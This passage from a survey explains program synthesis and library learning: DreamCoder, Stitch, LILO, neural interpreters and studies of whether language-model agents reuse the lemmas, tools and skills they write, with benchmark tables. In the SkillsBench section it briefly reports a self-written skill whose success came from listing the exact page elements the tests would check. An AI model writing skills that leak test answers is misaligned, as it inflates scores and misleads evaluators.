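The number of questions depends on how likely the right program seemed at the start. If its group begins with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and every answer removes at least half of the remaining probability, nine questions are enough. The algorithm can still return the wrong program if a wrong group starts with a higher probability and agrees with every answer. On CodeARC, a benchmark of hidden Python functions, the method beat an agent that relied on the language model alone by up to 22 percentage points. Chan and Cotterell found that the model's inaccurate probabilities limited the method's accuracy.

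### Turning reasoning into a solver

*ReaComp*, whose text-replacement benchmark appears in the previous section, describes how to use language models to build a solver that runs without them, so that they don't have to reason through each new problem. A language model first attempts about 100 tasks, and the system saves its reasoning from successes and failures. A coding agent, which is a language model that can edit and run files, then uses this record to write the solver, an ordinary Python program that searches for text-replacement programs. The agent tests the solver on the same tasks and revises it.

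*ReaComp* compares several methods on the harder version of the benchmark, which has 1,216 tasks with up to 20 replacements each. The costs given for solvers are the costs of building them.

| Method | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, best of 32 attempts | 68.4% | $57.83 |
| Coding agent, working on each task separately | 24.9% | about $224 |
| One solver written by the same coding agent | 74.7% | $0.85 |
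| Seven solvers together | 84.7% | $7.11 |
| Seven solvers, then the language model on unsolved tasks | 85.8% | $19.89 |

The same coding agent did far better when it wrote one solver than when it worked on each task individually. A solver can test large numbers of combinations systematically and with little computation, while the language models often repeated themselves or got stuck in loops. On the easier version, with at most five replacements, the language model still scored slightly higher than the seven solvers, at 93.8 percent compared with 91.3 percent.

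A task counts as solved if the program reproduces all its examples, even if a different program generated them. On average, the solvers' programs were more complex than the originals. But most of the solvers also worked, without modification, on a real problem from historical linguistics, predicting how sounds change between related languages. Together they got 80.1 percent right.

### Learning to carry out an algorithm

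In the systems described so far, an ordinary interpreter runs the finished program. In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas (2015) trained a network to run the programs as well. At each step, the network receives the current program and a small part of the data, and chooses which subprogram to call next, with what settings, and whether to stop. Each program is stored as a list of numbers that the network has learned to act on.

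To add 96 and 125, for example, the network works on a scratch pad with rows for the two numbers, the carried digits and the answer. The program ADD calls ADD1, which adds 6 and 5, writes 1 and carries 1. ADD then calls LSHIFT, which moves one column to the left, and repeats the two calls there.

The network learned from execution traces, which list every call that a correct program makes. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, it added correctly at every length tested, up to 3,000 digits. Sorting was harder, and after training on lists of up to 20 items, the network could sort lists of up to about 60. It had learned each step well enough, but on longer lists it moved across the list the wrong number of times because it had not learned when to stop repeating the steps.

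Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, solved this by changing the traces so that programs call themselves. ADD handles one column and then calls itself to do the rest. The network's working memory resets at each call, so it treats every column the same way, however long the number is. The recursive programs for addition and three kinds of sorting were correct on all valid inputs tested.

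Recursion also makes it possible to prove the program correct. A column has only 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, so a person can check that the network handles every case that can arise in a single call. If it does, and if each call leaves a smaller problem, the whole program is correct for numbers of any length. But someone who already knew the algorithm had to write the traces, so the network learned to carry out steps that people had chosen rather than finding its own.

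### Learning a new language from examples

*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) describes the Neural Language Interpreter (NLI), a system that learns its own instructions. Its vocabulary consists of 512 numbered tokens, which have no meaning at first. One network, the inductor, turns a few input-output examples into a program, a sequence of these tokens. A second network, the interpreter, runs the program one token at a time. At each step, it takes the current list and a token and produces the list for the next step.

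The interpreter uses the same network at every step, so a token can have the same effect wherever it appears, and this is how it becomes an instruction. One token is a no-op, which leaves the list unchanged and can be used to pad a short program to a fixed length.

Training needs only input-output examples, not programs. The system sets aside one example, and the inductor writes a program from the others. The interpreter runs this program on the input from the example set aside, and gradient descent adjusts both networks to reduce the error in the output. A small penalty on the number of different tokens encourages the networks to reuse tokens.

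To let gradient descent choose between tokens, which normally have no halfway points, NLI puts a mixture of tokens in each place. The inductor gives every token a score, and a formula called Gumbel-Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

shares = softmax((scores + random noise) / τ)

Here, softmax is a standard function that gives higher scores larger shares, and τ is the temperature. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1. Ignoring the noise, a temperature of 8 gives them shares of 53 and 47 percent, while a temperature of 0.5 gives 88 and 12 percent. Training starts at 8, where small adjustments can shift the balance between tokens, and gradually falls to 0.5, where one token usually dominates. The interpreter's outputs are treated similarly. Lowering the temperature too fast ruins the training. In one test, accuracy was 0 when the temperature was lowered over 1,000 training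 steps, 41 percent over 5,000, and 100 percent over 10,000 or more.

Gradient descent also helps after training. The inductor's program is a first guess, and the system can improve it by adjusting the mixtures so that the program fits the examples better. The interpreter stays fixed during this search. The search usually starts from 1,024 points and takes 100 steps from each, so it requires a lot of computation.

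### The shift experiment

In one experiment, Macfarlane and colleagues trained NLI to shift a list to the left, with the items that fall off the front moving to the end. Shifting [8, 2, 5, 9] by one gives [2, 5, 9, 8]. They trained the system on shifts of 1 to 5 and tested it on shifts of 6 to 10. NLI formed two instructions, token 231 to shift the list by one place and token 476 to shift it by two, although it could have learned a separate token for each of the five training shifts.

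| Shift | Program |
|---|---|
| 1 | 231 |
| 2 | 231 231 |
| 3 | 231 231 231 |
| 4 | 231 476 231 |
| 5 | 231 476 476 |
| 8 (not in training) | 231 231 231 231 476 476 |

The program for a shift of 8 is correct because it makes four shifts of one place and two shifts of two. It is not the shortest, since four copies of 476 would produce the same shift.

Macfarlane and colleagues ran two more experiments of this kind. In one, NLI trained on long shifts and had to work out short ones. In the other, it trained on more than 20 single operations, such as reversing a list, and had to combine them. The table shows its accuracy on the new tasks.

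| Training | Test | First guess | Best of many guesses | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shifts of 1 to 5 | shifts of 6 to 10 | 0% | 10% | 99% |
| shifts of 7 to 9 | shifts of 1 to 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| single operations | combinations of operations | 17% | 23% | 91% |

Without the search, NLI did no better than ordinary neural networks. The inductor had never seen examples of an 8-place shift, so it could not recognise one. But the instructions still worked, and the search could find a new way to combine them. Gradient search alone is not enough, because when Macfarlane and colleagues used it on an earlier system that stores a whole program as one block of numbers, that system reached only 3 percent on the longer shifts.

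The tasks are simple, and NLI's language lacks much of what ordinary programs need. It has no if-then instruction, and its instructions can't take a number, so NLI can't learn a general "shift by k". On a benchmark based on DeepCoder's list language, NLI was competitive with an earlier system that had learned from the correct programs. NLI did better on longer programs, but worse when a task required familiar operations in a new order or a familiar operation with a new function inside it.

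### Inspection, testing and longer problems

A program that DeepCoder finds or a language model writes consists of instructions with known definitions. People can read it, and it runs without the network that helped produce it. NLI's programs are harder to inspect. The sequence 231 476 231 is short, but the meaning of 231 is spread over the interpreter's weights, and people can discover it only by watching what the token does. Even the sequence may be a simplification, because the program that NLI finally runs can still contain mixtures of tokens.

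These programs can fail on inputs that nobody tested. Cai and colleagues ruled this out for their recursive programs, which had few enough cases to check completely. When a complete check is impossible, a system can at least check each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) describes a method from the company CoreThink AI that builds programs from ten primitives, six of which contain a small language model. Each primitive has a required input type and a condition that its output must satisfy. The search works backwards from the required result to primitives that could produce it, then to the inputs those primitives need. When Bhat replaced this search with random choices among programs whose types fitted, the median program's score fell from 65.6 to 17.5 percent. Checking a language model's output can catch some errors, but it doesn't prove that the output is correct.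 Some tasks, such as writing a summary, also have no clear intermediate results to check.

Longer problems can mean longer inputs or longer programs. Ordinary code handles longer inputs easily, because a loop or a SORT works on a list of any length, as Chaudhuri notes of loops. Longer inputs are harder for a network that carries out every step itself, as the failures at sorting more than 60 items show. Longer programs are hard for both guided search and language models. DeepCoder's search time still grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the language model in *ReaComp* scored 93.8 percent on the easier benchmark but 68.4 percent on the harder one. NLI went from shifts of 5 to shifts of 10 with almost no loss, but all its lists had 20 items, and a longer shift only repeats the same two instructions more times.

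## How does a system turn old solutions into new building blocks?

A program becomes shorter, and usually easier to find, when one operation replaces several of its steps. Library learning creates such operations automatically. The system looks for fragments that recur in programs it has already found, names the most useful ones and adds them to its language.

### Compressing old solutions

Suppose a system has written programs in the list language to find the largest, second largest and third largest number. All three programs begin with SORT REVERSE, which the system could store under the name DESCENDING.

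| | Original program | Steps | Program with DESCENDING | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | SORT REVERSE HEAD | 3 | DESCENDING HEAD | 2 |
| Second largest | SORT REVERSE TAIL HEAD | 4 | DESCENDING TAIL HEAD | 3 |
| Third largest | SORT REVERSE TAIL TAIL HEAD | 5 | DESCENDING TAIL TAIL HEAD | 4 |
| Definition of DESCENDING | | 0 | SORT REVERSE | 2 |
| Total | | 12 | | 11 |

The new operation shortens each program by one step, but its definition takes two steps, so the total falls only from 12 to 11. With just the first two tasks, the total would be 7 with or without the new operation.

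Researchers call this total the description length. Because it includes the library, storing everything doesn't reduce it. Storing the whole program for the third largest number, for example, would add five steps to the library and remove only four from the programs. A good fragment has to be long enough to shorten the programs that use it and general enough to occur often. SORT REVERSE TAIL saves two steps each time but occurs in only two of the three programs, so it also gives a total of 11. If the system then solves "fourth largest", the longer fragment gives the lower total, 15 compared with 16.

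Compression also makes some searches shorter. With the five primitives, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 chains of five steps, the length needed for "third largest". Adding DESCENDING as a sixth operation cuts the program to four steps, which leaves 6⁴ = 1,296 chains. But programs that don't use DESCENDING become harder to find. The third smallest number still takes four steps (SORT TAIL TAIL HEAD), while the number of four-step chains rises from 625 to 1,296.

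### How DreamCoder works

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that learns a library and a neural network together. The system starts with a basic language and a collection of tasks, typically 100 to 200, and repeats three phases.

In the solving phase, DreamCoder takes a random batch of tasks and tries programs from most to least probable until time runs out. A recognition network estimates the probabilities from each task's examples, much as DeepCoder's network does. DreamCoder keeps up to five programs for each task.

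In the compression phase, the system looks for new operations that would shorten these programs. Two programs can share an idea without sharing much text, so searching for repeated text isn't enough. In one example, the first program doubles every number in a list and the second subtracts 1 from every number. Both go through the list item by item, but the arithmetic differs and sits in the middle of the loop, where it interrupts the code they share.

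DreamCoder therefore refactors the programs, which means rewriting them without changing what they compute. For instance, it can turn 5 + 5 into "x + x, where x is 5" or "x + 5, where x is 5". Some rewritten versions of the two list programs move the arithmetic out of the loop, which leaves the same code in both. That code is a well-known operation called map, which applies any function to every item of a list. This example has about 10¹⁴ refactorings, far too many to examine separately, so DreamCoder represents them all in a graph of about a million nodes, in which different versions share their common parts.

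The third phase, which Ellis and colleagues call dreaming, trains the recognition network. A couple of hundred tasks are too few, so DreamCoder makes up more. It assembles random programs from the current library, runs them, and treats the results as new tasks. The network learns to predict the most probable program for each one, and also trains on real tasks that DreamCoder has solved. Training on only the most probable program teaches the network to avoid pointless variants such as x + 1 + 0. In a small arithmetic test, 2.5 percent of the programs sampled from the network added a zero, compared with more than 30 percent when training did not single out one program.

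All three phases work towards a high value of the same score:

J(D, θ) = P(D, θ) × ∏ₓ Σᵨ P(x | ρ) × P(ρ | D, θ)

Here D is the library, θ holds a weight for each operation, x stands for a task and ρ for a program. The formula has three parts:

- P(D, θ) is the probability given to the library in advance. It falls as the definitions in the library get longer.
- P(x | ρ) measures how well a program fits a task. For list tasks, it is 1 if the program gets every example right and 0 otherwise.
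- P(ρ | D, θ) is the probability of producing the program by choosing operations at random from the library, according to their weights.

The formula adds up the last two parts over all programs for a task, then multiplies the sums for all tasks together. There are infinitely many programs, so DreamCoder includes only the five or fewer it has kept for each task.

In the list example, if all operations are equally likely, five random choices from the original language produce the program for "third largest" once in 3,125 tries. With DESCENDING, four choices produce it once in 1,296 tries. A library that shortens the solutions usually makes them more probable, but the first part of the score penalises long definitions.

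### What DreamCoder learned

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight domains.

| Domain | What a program has to do |
|---|---|
| Lists | turn one list of numbers into another |
| Text editing | change text as the examples show |
| Drawing | move a pen to reproduce a picture |
| Block towers | move a simulated hand to rebuild a tower |
| Text patterns | describe a type of text, such as prices or phone numbers |
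| Formula fitting | reproduce the values of a mathematical function |
| Physics | express 60 laws and identities, given numerical data |
| Basic programming | solve 20 introductory exercises |

Tests on new tasks in the first six domains compared DreamCoder with other methods, including versions of itself without the library or without the network. DreamCoder did at least as well as the best alternative every time. In drawing and tower building it solved nearly all the tasks, while neither reduced version ever solved more than 60 percent.

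The new operations build on one another. To sort a list, DreamCoder used an operation it had learned for finding the n-th largest number, which itself used learned operations for finding a maximum and filtering a list. DreamCoder found this sorting program in less than ten minutes. The same program has 32 function calls when written in the original primitives, and a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

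On physics problems, DreamCoder began with arithmetic and general list operations. It first built vector operations, then a general inverse-square law, which it used for both gravity and electric force. It solved 84.3 percent of the problems on average and 93.3 percent in its best run. EC2, an earlier system with simpler compression, averaged 81.1 percent, so better refactoring made only a modest difference on these problems.

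Refactoring mattered more in basic programming. DreamCoder started with recursion (a program calling itself) and a few operations from the 1959 version of the language Lisp. After about five days on 64 processors, it had solved all 20 exercises and reinvented several standard operations, including map. EC2 could not solve the harder exercises.

DreamCoder still depends on people to choose suitable tasks. Some must be easy enough to solve in the basic language, and the operations learned from their solutions must be useful for harder tasks. Ellis and colleagues note that easy tasks about lists would not prepare the system for hard tasks about graphs.

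### How Stitch speeds up compression

Refactoring takes a lot of time and memory because the number of possible versions of a program grows exponentially with the number of rewriting steps. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stitch, which leaves the old programs as they are and builds new operations piece by piece.

Suppose three programs contain these expressions:

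- 3 + (2 + 4) × 2
- 3 + 4 × (3 + x)
- 3 + x × (2 + 1)

Stitch builds patterns with holes. The pattern "3 + ?" fits in four places, including the expression 3 + x inside the second line. Filling the hole with a multiplication gives "3 + ? × ?", which fits in three places. Turning the two remaining holes into inputs a and b gives a new operation that computes 3 + a × b.

Filling a hole can remove places where a pattern fits, but it can never add any. This lets Stitch rule out many patterns at once. Suppose it has already found an operation that saves 50 symbols, and the expressions that fit some other pattern contain only 40 symbols in total. Neither that pattern nor any extension of it can save more than 40, so Stitch drops them all.

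On programs from five of DreamCoder's domains, Stitch usually compressed at least as well as DreamCoder, while running 1,000 to 10,000 times faster and using about a hundredth of the memory. Bowers and colleagues also tested eight larger collections, each with 250 programs for drawing objects or building towers. Stitch learned up to ten operations from 80 percent of each collection, and these made the remaining programs 2.5 to 11.6 times shorter. DreamCoder's method could not find any operations in these collections, even with several hours and 256 gigabytes of memory.

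Stitch is fast because it compares only the text of programs, but for the same reason it misses some similarities. It cannot match 2 × 8 with 7 × 2, although both double a number, and it cannot discover map from the two list programs above. Bowers and colleagues overcame much of this limitation by running one round of DreamCoder's rewriting before Stitch. The two steps together still took less than 2 percent of DreamCoder's computing time.

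### Naming the new operations

In *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes programs from task descriptions, an enumerating search looks for further solutions, and Stitch compresses the results. Stitch gives its new operations labels such as fn_42, which don't describe what the operations do. A language model therefore receives each new operation with examples of its use, and writes a name and a short explanation. LILO rebuilds the library in every round, so it can drop operations that looked useful only at first.

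In the text-editing tasks, for example, Stitch extracted the expression "a or e or i or o or u". The language model named it vowel_regex, and LILO used it to define consonants as "not vowel_regex". To find the vowels, an enumerating search would have had to look among 26⁵ (about 12 million) combinations of letters.

Grand and colleagues tested several versions in three domains. The table shows the average percentage of new tasks solved.

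| | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder, with task descriptions | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model, unnamed library | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model, named library | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Language model and enumeration, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| Full LILO | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

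Adding a library of unnamed operations made the language model worse in all three domains. Naming the operations recovered part of the loss in two domains, but the model still did better without a library, by 13 points in text editing, 11 in drawing and less than one in questions about scenes. Full LILO had the highest averages. It beat the same system without a library by 11 points in drawing, though its results there varied widely over only three runs, and by less than one point in the other two domains.

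The libraries were much more useful to ordinary search than to a language model. When Grand and colleagues ran an enumerating search without a language model, it solved 22 percent of the text-editing tasks in the original language, 41.6 percent with DreamCoder's library and 64.3 percent with LILO's. In drawing, the figures were 0.9, 30.6 and 41.1 percent. This makes sense because each extra step in a program makes an enumerating search take longer, whereas a language model can easily write a long but familiar piece of code.

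Some of the descriptions were wrong. One described a drawing operation as doubling the length of a line when the length stayed the same. Such mistakes can mislead people and the language model that uses the library later. Codex, an early OpenAI language model, wrote LILO's programs, so newer models might handle unfamiliar operations better.

The shortest version of ordinary code is often not the best, because it can be very hard to read. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measures description length by how predictable the code is to a language model. Its system, Librarian, generates several rewrites of related Python programs and keeps the one with the lowest description length, as long as it passes at least as many tests as the original. On collections of 30 competition programs, description length fell by 47 percent. But 38 percent of the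 new library functions were used only once, so a low description length doesn't guarantee that every function is reusable.

### Choosing operations for future tasks

DreamCoder, Stitch and LILO choose operations that would have shortened past solutions. This helps with future tasks only if they resemble the past ones. After a system has solved "largest" and "second largest", storing SORT REVERSE would not reduce the total description length. Storing it would still be worthwhile if the next tasks were "third largest" and "fourth largest", but not if they were about the smallest numbers. The tests of Stitch could not reveal this problem, because the new programs came from the same collections as the old ones.

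Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, studied whether people look ahead when they choose what to keep. Participants rebuilt patterns on a grid of 10 by 10 squares, starting from simple shapes such as lines and a triangle. They could add, subtract, overlap, reflect or invert shapes, and save any intermediate result as a "helper" for later puzzles. Two experiments, with 30 people each, differed in how the puzzles were related:

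- The first had 14 puzzles, each of which extended an earlier pattern. Saving finished patterns was therefore a good strategy.
- The second had 16 puzzles in groups of four. The patterns in a group shared a hidden component. One added a shape to it, one subtracted a shape, one kept only the overlap with a shape, and one inverted the component before adding a shape. Here it was better to save the component than the finished pattern.

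*Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving* (Zhao, Sansone and colleagues, 2026) describes the first experiment in more detail. Participants solved 92.4 percent of the puzzles and saved 470 helpers. Helpers appeared in 21 percent of their steps on the first puzzle and 87 percent on the last. People took longer when a search with a library had to examine more programs, but their time had no clear relation to the length of the program in the basic language. This suggests that people also searched by treating each helper as a single step.

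Hernandez Cano and colleagues compared people with six computer models.

| Model | What it saves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No library | nothing | ran out of computation on puzzle 7 in the first experiment and puzzle 9 in the second |
| Greedy | the finished pattern | completed the first experiment, but failed from puzzle 9 in the second |
| Random | randomly chosen intermediate steps and solutions | failed the last four puzzles of the first experiment |
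| Past compression | parts that most shorten the solutions so far | completed both |
| GPT-5.2 | functions that the language model chooses to write | completed both |
| GPT-5.2 with history | the same, but with all earlier puzzles and solutions in view | completed both |

They then measured how much each library would shorten the solutions to the whole sequence, including puzzles still to come. They scored each helper by multiplying its size by the number of places where it could be used. In the first experiment, the helpers that people saved most often were nearly as good as the best choice in hindsight, as were those from past compression. In the second, people's helpers stayed close to the best choice, while past compression and both versions of GPT-5.2 did worse.

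Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people choose helpers for future tasks. The evidence is indirect, because they did not build a model that predicts future puzzles and show that it behaves like people. People may have saved the hidden components for another reason, such as their looking like natural units. The measure also pooled the group's most popular helpers, and this pooled library may be better than a typical person's.

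Building a system that looks ahead would be difficult. Hernandez Cano and colleagues proved that even choosing the single best helper for past tasks is NP-complete in a very simple language, so no known method is fast in every case. A system that looks ahead must also estimate which tasks are likely to come.

### Letting a teacher plan ahead

A teacher who knows the later tasks can do the planning instead. *Teaching a Minimalist Machine to Discover Recursive Programs for Arithmetic* (Magiera, Wiebel-Herboth and Jäkel, 2026) describes a system that starts with an empty library and receives tasks in an order based on primary school teaching. It keeps every operation it learns, without compression.

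The Minimalist Machine first learns to pick out, compare and swap the parts of a pair, and then learns which number follows which. It uses these skills to build an operation that moves one unit from the second number of a pair to the first, turning (2, 3) into (3, 2). Addition repeats this operation until the second number is zero, giving (5, 0), so the answer is 5. Subtraction reduces both numbers together, from (5, 3) to (4, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 0), leaving 2. Later lessons lead to multiplication and division.

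The machine discovers repetition by using an operation inside its own definition, without being given a template for it. But the people who wrote the lessons chose the examples and their order with arithmetic in mind, so the machine doesn't have to work out which operations will be useful later.

*Recursive Formation and First-Class Reuse of Compositional Capabilities* (Lin, 2026) describes FormCraft, a system that checks new operations before storing them and can build later ones from them. Its store grew from 12 records to 26, and then to 38. On 12 tasks, search took 16,570 attempts when the system had to rebuild earlier operations, but 144 when it could call the stored solution directly. The experiment shows how much search storage can save on tasks the system has already solved, but it did not test whether stored operations help with new tasks.

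## Do language models reuse the tools and skills they write?

Library learning is useful only if later programs reuse parts of earlier ones, as DreamCoder's did. Many newer systems have a language model write the library, and some solve more problems than the model alone even though they rarely use the same entry twice.

The best-known early example is Voyager, a 2023 system that played the video game Minecraft and kept a growing store of skills. A skill is a stored procedure, in code or in written instructions, that a language-model agent can load and follow. Voyager's skills were programs, and the same language model wrote each one, revised it according to what happened in the game, and checked whether it had worked. Storing skills is attractive because a program for building a hut can call an existing program for collecting wood, so the agent doesn't have to work out how to collect wood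 again. In *MUSE-Autoskill*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) trace a long line of later systems back to Voyager.

### Counting reuse in mathematics

LEGO-Prover, published in 2024, applied the idea to proofs. It uses a language model to turn proofs written in English into formal ones that the program Isabelle can check. Mathematicians build long proofs from lemmas, smaller results that they can prove once and cite again, so a library of lemmas should be useful. One part of the system, the prover, attempts the problems and requests lemmas that might help. Another, the evolver, tries to prove these and rewrites old lemmas to make them more useful.

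LEGO-Prover learned more than 20,000 lemmas across four evaluation runs on competition problems. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, searched for these lemmas in the published logs of its 495 successful proofs. Only 1,233 lemmas, about 6 percent, were in the prover's input when it wrote a successful proof. Exactly one appeared word for word in two proofs. To allow for small edits, the researchers also counted a lemma as reused if its name appeared in a second proof. That raised the total to six, none of which appeared in a third proof.

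TroVE, another 2024 system, writes Python functions to solve mathematical word problems. It generates 15 programs for each problem: five without using its function library, five with a new helper function, and five with a function from the library. It then returns the most common answer. TroVE's logs were not public, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran it again on 3,201 test questions and came within 2 percentage points of the published accuracy. The final libraries held 15 functions in total. Correct solutions reused library functions three times, a test for prime numbers twice and a test for perfect squares once.

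### Removing the library

A lemma can help without appearing in the final proof, for example by giving the model a pattern to imitate. Counting copies would not detect this kind of help, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes.

Researchers tested a version of TroVE without reuse on four branches of mathematics. They dropped the five programs that draw on the library and generated more of the other two kinds, keeping the total at 15. This version did better in three branches, and the difference was statistically significant in two. In number theory, accuracy rose from 25.8 to 29.0 percent. The original did slightly better in geometry, but its library there contained only lines that load standard Python packages.

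A modified version of LEGO-Prover used separate databases for each problem, so no lemma could pass from one problem to another. It solved only one fewer problem than the original. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for TroVE, because the test used only 12 problems and two runs, and a library has few chances to help on so few problems.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest that TroVE's gains came from voting rather than reuse. Suppose each program is right 40 percent of the time, and the wrong ones scatter over many different answers. Among 15 programs, the right answer then gets about six votes and usually wins, even though most of the programs are wrong. For LEGO-Prover, they suggest the gains came from self-correction. When Isabelle rejects a proof, the failed lemmas go back into the list of requests and the evolver tries them again, which gives the system more chances at the same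 problem.

They studied two systems on two collections of problems that may offer little to reuse, so they do not conclude that these systems are incapable of learning a library. After reading TroVE's questions, they suspected that the questions were too varied and that Python's standard packages already covered what the questions had in common. The prime-number test supports the second suspicion, since SymPy, a widely used mathematics package, already has one.

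### Comparing at equal cost

In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) re-examined LEGO-Prover with three newer OpenAI models and distinguished using a lemma from reusing it. With GPT-4o-mini, the prover copied a lemma from its input word for word in 13 of 189 successful proofs, so it could use lemmas. But no model copied the same lemma into two proofs.

They also checked whether the prover borrowed from lemmas more loosely. For each lemma, they measured the share of its words that they would have to delete or replace for the rest to appear in the proof in the same order. The prover's proofs resembled the lemmas in its input more closely than similar lemmas it had not received, which suggests that it adapted some of the input lemmas. This difference disappeared when they counted only lemmas that resembled at least two proofs, and a typical lemma was useful for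 one problem.

The second part of the study concerned cost. LEGO-Prover is usually compared with a simpler method, Draft-Sketch-Prove, which asks the model to translate the whole proof directly and keeps no library. Both methods get the same number of attempts, but each LEGO-Prover attempt costs about 6 times as much with the two GPT-4o models and 14 times as much with o3-mini, largely because the evolver runs throughout. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The two more expensive models attempted only a random part of the test set.

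| Model and share of test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all problems | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20% of problems | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini, 10% of problems | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

With the stronger models, LEGO-Prover does better than Draft-Sketch-Prove when both get the same number of attempts, but not when both have the same cost. Because a library might need time to become useful, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also ran Draft-Sketch-Prove for longer, up to roughly LEGO-Prover's full budget with the two GPT-4o models. LEGO-Prover never gained a clear lead in these longer comparisons.

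Extra computation could explain similar results elsewhere. The DynaSaur paper reports that its agent, which writes its own tools, achieved a record score on a benchmark but reused few of those tools directly. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues knew of no earlier study of such a library that had held the amount of computation equal. They suggest letting a compression algorithm choose the library's entries, as LILO does, although LILO's library mainly helped its ordinary search.

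### Skills that agents write for themselves

For agents, a skill now usually means a folder with a file of instructions and sometimes scripts or reference material. Anthropic introduced this format in 2025, and other companies' agents can use it too. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark to test whether such skills help.

The current version has 87 tasks, chosen from 400 submissions, in areas such as finance, engineering and earth science. Each task runs in its own container, an isolated environment with the necessary files. Test scripts check the agent's output and return pass or fail, so no language model acts as judge. The curated skills must explain how to do a class of tasks, and they cannot include file names, values or expected answers from the task itself. Agents attempt every task three times with these skills and three times without.

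Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. The effect can be large when a task depends on one piece of specialist knowledge. In one task, agents had to use river flow records to find places at risk of flooding. They passed 1.9 percent of the time without skills and 68.5 percent with a skill that named the statistical method the US Geological Survey uses. But curated skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some of those skills prescribed a complicated procedure where a simple one would have worked.

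Li and colleagues then tested whether agents could write the skills themselves. In a first session, they told an agent to read the task and write skills for it without solving it. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
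| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with self-written skills than with no skills, and 18.2 to 24.8 points higher with curated ones. Li and colleagues read a small number of runs, mostly ones with extreme results, to find out why.

- In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini runs, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills.
- In Claude Code, both sessions shared one trial, and writing the skill could use it up. On one task the first agent had already produced a correct file, but it put the file in a temporary folder because its instructions were not to solve the task.
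- Some skills contained confident mistakes. One stated that a 3D scan was in millimetres, and the second agent accepted this and got a mass wrong by a factor of 1,000.
- The clearest success was closer to a leaked answer. The skill listed the exact page elements that the tests would check.

These observations don't fully account for the loss. An agent that never opens a skill should do about as well as one that has none, yet Codex and Gemini lost the most. Missing runs could explain up to 3 points of Gemini's loss and about 1 point for the other two. The scan example is also less clear than it looks, because Li and colleagues later changed that task's tests to accept millimetres.

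The SkillsBench result is also reported as a much smaller loss, 1.3 points. That figure comes from the first version, dated February 2026, which prompted the agent to write down useful procedures and then solve the task itself. Across five combinations of agent and model, the changes ranged from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 5.6. The later version gives the skills to a fresh agent, which has to discover them and cannot see the reasoning behind them. This test is harder and closer to how people would use stored skills. The two versions have no models in common in this condition, so their results don't show how much of the difference comes from the change in design.

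### Gains from writing after success

MUSE-Autoskill, an agent from ByteDance, scored higher on much the same tasks when it used skills it had written. Lin and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.5 on 75 SkillsBench tasks. The agent first attempted each task without skills. If it succeeded, it turned the record of that run into a skill, which Lin and colleagues then tested in five new runs. The average score rose from 46.95 to 53.42 percent, compared with 59.67 percent for human-written skills.

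However, Lin and colleagues tested each skill on the same task it came from, which they acknowledge may overstate the gains. MUSE-Autoskill produced usable skills for 47 tasks. On those, its score rose from 74.9 to 85.2 percent, above the 81.2 percent it reached with human-written skills. Its own skills thus made it more reliable at tasks it could already do. The published averages imply that without skills it scored nothing on the other 28 tasks, so it had no successes there to learn from. Human-written skills raised its score on those tasks to about 24 percent, which means they also let it do new tasks.

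A skill drawn from one successful run can lower the score even on the same task. One for controlling a simulated heating system cut the score from 80 to 20 percent because it relied on a calibration that had suited the original run. Other skills worked very well. One for filling in an economic spreadsheet named the right software package and added a final check of the results, and the score rose from 20 to 100 percent. The skills also helped a different agent, Hermes, whose score rose from 59.0 to 82.8 percent on the 47 tasks.

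Codex with GPT-5.5 appears in both studies. It lost 11.3 points in SkillsBench, where it had to write skills before anyone had solved the task, and gained 2.7 points in the other study, where it wrote them after a success. The scoring and the exact set of tasks also differed, but the most obvious reason for the different results is when the skills were written, since a skill written beforehand is a guess about what will work.

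### Gains on later tasks

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOS*, came closer to testing what a library is for. SkillOS has two language models. The executor carries out tasks with the help of stored skills, and the curator reads the record of each attempt, then adds, revises or deletes skills. Only the curator learns. It trains on groups of related tasks that start with an empty library, and receives the reward

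r = r_task + r_edits + 0.1 × r_quality + 0.05 × r_length

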